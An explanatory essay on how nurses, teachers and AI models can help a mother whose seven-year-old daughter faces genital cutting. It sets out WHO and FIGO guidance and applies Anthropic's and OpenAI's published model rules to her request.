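The mother has good reasons to hesitate. Her husband may turn violent, her in-laws may throw her out, or officials may take her daughter away. A helper should ask whether she is safe before urging her to confront anyone. A nurse or teacher who has to report or follow child protection procedures should say so early, so that the mother knows what may happen if she gives names and dates. But protecting the girl doesn't require her mother's permission, and if the danger is serious and imminent, the nurse may have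 to act even if the mother begs her not to.

A teacher sees the girl almost every day without her relatives. She may notice that the girl is frightened about a coming trip or has heard talk of a ceremony, and she can find out what the girl herself wants. She can also make sure the girl knows which adult to go to, and notice if the girl doesn't return after the holidays.

If prevention fails, the mother needs to know when her daughter should go to hospital. Heavy bleeding, fainting, fever and being unable to urinate are reasons to go immediately, even if relatives object. She also needs to know that doctors will treat the girl, because fear of the police could delay care by hours. The girl may need care for years, and the nurse who provides it can talk to the family about any younger sisters.

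### What professional bodies advise

International health bodies now ask health workers to give nearly all of this help and to refuse to do the cutting. In April 2025, WHO published a guideline on preventing genital cutting and treating its complications. *Ending Female Genital Mutilation*, a September 2025 statement by FIGO, the international federation of obstetricians and gynaecologists, says the guideline adds clinical care, mental health support and prevention to WHO's earlier recommendations and strongly opposes medicalisation, meaning cutting by health workers. WHO's Pascale Allotey, quoted in Ova's *WHO Issues New Recommendations To End Rising “Medicalised” Female Genital Mutilation* on a Malaysian health news site, asks health workers to be "agents for change rather than perpetrators" and to give good care to those who suffer the effects.

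FIGO calls female genital mutilation (FGM) a human rights violation, an extreme form of gender-based violence and a public health emergency. On 8 October, it joined UNFPA, two WHO regional offices, the international midwives' confederation and the Asian Network to End FGM/C in issuing UNFPA's *Do No Harm* (2025), a statement against the medicalisation of FGM in Asia and the Pacific. In the midwives' version, International Confederation of Midwives' *Do No Harm* (2025), the signatories estimate that 80 million girls and women living in Asia have undergone cutting. They declare that "FGM is never safe" and call it a misconception that cutting is less harmful when a health professional does it.

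Cutting is never safe, but a nurse may sometimes make it less dangerous, since clean instruments presumably prevent some infections. The signatories' claim that she can't is stronger in their own region, because health workers in Indonesia and Malaysia have often cut more than the traditional practitioners they replaced. It would be much harder to defend in a place where the alternative is infibulation by an untrained cutter. A nurse doesn't need that claim to refuse. She can admit to the mother that a clinic might lower the risk of infection and explain that she still won't injure a healthy child.

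### Questions in between

A nurse should warn the mother about emergencies before the cutting, even though this could reassure relatives who were afraid of what might happen. The reasons to rush a child to hospital are also reasons not to cut her, and listing them cannot help anyone do the cutting. The warning also commits nobody to anything, whereas a nurse who agrees to wait in the next room offers the family her presence on the day.

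A nurse will find it harder to answer a mother who asks which form of cutting is least dangerous. More severe forms carry greater risks, and a mother who has lost every other argument may want to plead for a less severe one. The nurse can explain the risks without recommending or arranging any form. She should add that a promise of a milder cut is unreliable, since the Sudanese women who reported "just a prick" had undergone much more. If she helps the family choose a form of cutting, the objections to offering a ritual nick apply to her too.

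A similar distinction applies to medical preparation. A child who is due a tetanus vaccination should have it whether or not cutting is planned. If the family wants a blood test only so that the cutting can go ahead, the test is part of the preparation and the nurse should decline to do it. But if she already knows that the girl has a bleeding disorder, she should tell the family that cutting could kill her.

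A nurse might also be tempted to lie, like the Indonesian midwives who only pretend to cut. Pretending to cut a seven-year-old would mean frightening her and handling her genitals without a medical reason, and relatives who found out might have her cut elsewhere. A false excuse for postponing the cutting is less risky for the girl, and many people would forgive it. But the nurse could still lose the trust she needs to persuade the family, so an honest reason is better if there is one.

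### The published rules for AI models

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* includes a few *hard constraints* that no argument can override, such as never helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Genital cutting isn't among them. Anthropic therefore leaves Claude to weigh the possible harms of an answer against its benefits, and lists several factors that affect how much a harm should count. Applied to guidance on the cutting, the main ones come out roughly as follows:

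| Factor | The mother's request |
|---|---|
| **Consent** | The girl has not given it |
| **Severity** | The injury is permanent |
| **Likelihood of harm** | High, since the family has set a date |
| **Vulnerability** | The person at risk is seven |
| **Whether the answer makes a difference** | Possibly little, if the information is freely available |
| **Whether the model is the direct cause** | No, someone else would do the cutting |

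The last two factors favour answering, and they correspond to the replaceability argument and to the view that accomplices are less to blame than principals. The other four favour refusing. Anthropic's example of consent is a user who wants information that could harm only himself, which is much the same as self-regarding risk. Anthropic also lets businesses that build on Claude allow franker answers for some purposes, including explicit information about illicit drugs on platforms for drug-related programmes. That is ordinary harm reduction, and the reasoning behind it does not extend to injuring a child.

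Anthropic doesn't treat the availability of information as decisive. In one of its examples, a user asks which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. Claude can explain what to keep apart, because the information is easy to find and helps people stay safe. If the user asks for detailed instructions for making the gas, Claude should be more hesitant, even though they are available elsewhere. The mother's question covers both kinds of information, since the signs that a girl needs a hospital are like the warning about chemicals and guidance on the cutting is like the instructions for making the gas.

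Anthropic uses a form of the replaceability argument to explain its own existence. It reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers focused on safety to be at the forefront. Whatever the merits of that argument for building AI, Anthropic doesn't let Claude freely justify an answer on the grounds that the user could get it elsewhere.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a version of the Model Spec organised around five values, including harm minimisation and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected, including the girl, and following relevant social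 and professional norms. Those norms may conflict in this case, because the family's custom requires what the professions forbid, so the model has to rely on the rules about harm.

The red lines in an earlier edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) included never letting its models facilitate acts of violence or child abuse. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new version with the one it replaced and found the red lines unchanged. OpenAI's example of child abuse is sexual imagery rather than genital cutting, but the rule also seems to cover guidance on injuring a seven-year-old.

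OpenAI also wants to give users as much freedom as is safe, and it promises ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. That promise supports telling the mother about emergencies and treatment. OpenAI relies more on ranked rules and Anthropic more on judgement, but under both sets of principles the model should decline to guide the cutting and help with the rest.

### What a model cannot check

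A nurse can ask to see the girl, ring an aunt or visit the family next week. An AI model usually has only what the user has typed. It cannot tell whether the user is the girl's mother, whether the date given for the cutting is real, or whether the user is the person who will do it.

For most kinds of help, it hardly matters whether the person's story is true. If a novelist made it up, a model does no harm by explaining how to find an ally in the family. Guidance on cutting would be dangerous if the story were false, and wrong even if the mother could prove it, because she cannot consent for her daughter. A midwife's unverified claim about her job deserves more weight when she asks how to care for a woman who has already been cut, because that information helps patients and is of little use to a cutter.

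The mother's honesty creates an awkward problem, because a model would normally answer a question about cleaning equipment but should decline once she explains what the equipment is for. Anthropic gives a similar example, in which Claude should explain how to whittle a knife but refuse a user who wants the knife to kill his sister. Another mother could learn to leave out the purpose. A model cannot prevent this, but it can make honesty worthwhile by giving mothers who explain their situation much better help with everything else.

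A model can still give the mother substantial help. It can talk to her at midnight, in her own language, without telling the neighbours. It can explain the law, suggest which relative to approach first and draft a message to her husband. Anthropic asks Claude almost never to lie, but this standard covers only Claude's own statements. Whether Claude should help somebody else deceive depends on the likely harm, so it could help the mother write an excuse for sending her daughter to stay with an aunt, though it could not frighten the mother with false claims about the dangers of the practice.

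An AI model should look up a helpline number before giving it to her and offer an alternative, because she may not try again if the number no longer works. Her relatives may read her phone, and a plan to leave the house could then put her in danger, so the model should ask whether it is safe to discuss one. She may not return to the conversation, so the first reply should include the most urgent information and help her reach a person who can act where she lives.

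### One answer for a thousand senders

Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them, because its answers work more like policies than individual decisions. A nurse can sometimes make an exception, but a model that gives guidance to this mother will also give it to anyone who writes something similar.

Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 senders are students, writers or others who aren't asking about a real girl. In another 300 cases, the girl will be cut whatever the model answers. In the remaining 200, the family will hold back unless something reassures them. If guidance made each of the 300 cuttings 10% less harmful, it would prevent as much harm as stopping 30 ordinary cuttings. But each additional cutting would do 90% of the usual harm, so giving guidance would do more harm than good if it reassured at least 34 of the 200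 hesitant families, or about one in six. If guidance reduced the harm by only 5%, the threshold would be 16 families.

These numbers are invented, and a model's guidance might frighten some families into stopping. But even a 10% reduction may be optimistic, because the mother will probably not do the cutting herself, and the person who does may ignore advice from a phone. Some of the benefit is available without guidance on the cutting, since knowing when to go to a hospital could save a girl's life, so the guidance has to be judged by what it adds to that. The person who asked for it can also copy it and use it for other girls.

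The same exercise also gives a reason not to simply refuse. Some of the 1,000 senders are mothers who would have called a relative or a helpline if someone had suggested it, and a model that only declines helps none of them. Anthropic warns Claude never to assume that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe.

Published rules show what the companies intend, but their models may behave differently. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to its constitution. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's admission that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. To find out how a model responds to this mother, researchers would have to send her message in several languages, with and without the reason for it, and from senders who claim to be nurses or grandmothers. They would need to count as failures both replies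 that guide the cutting and replies that leave her with nobody to call.
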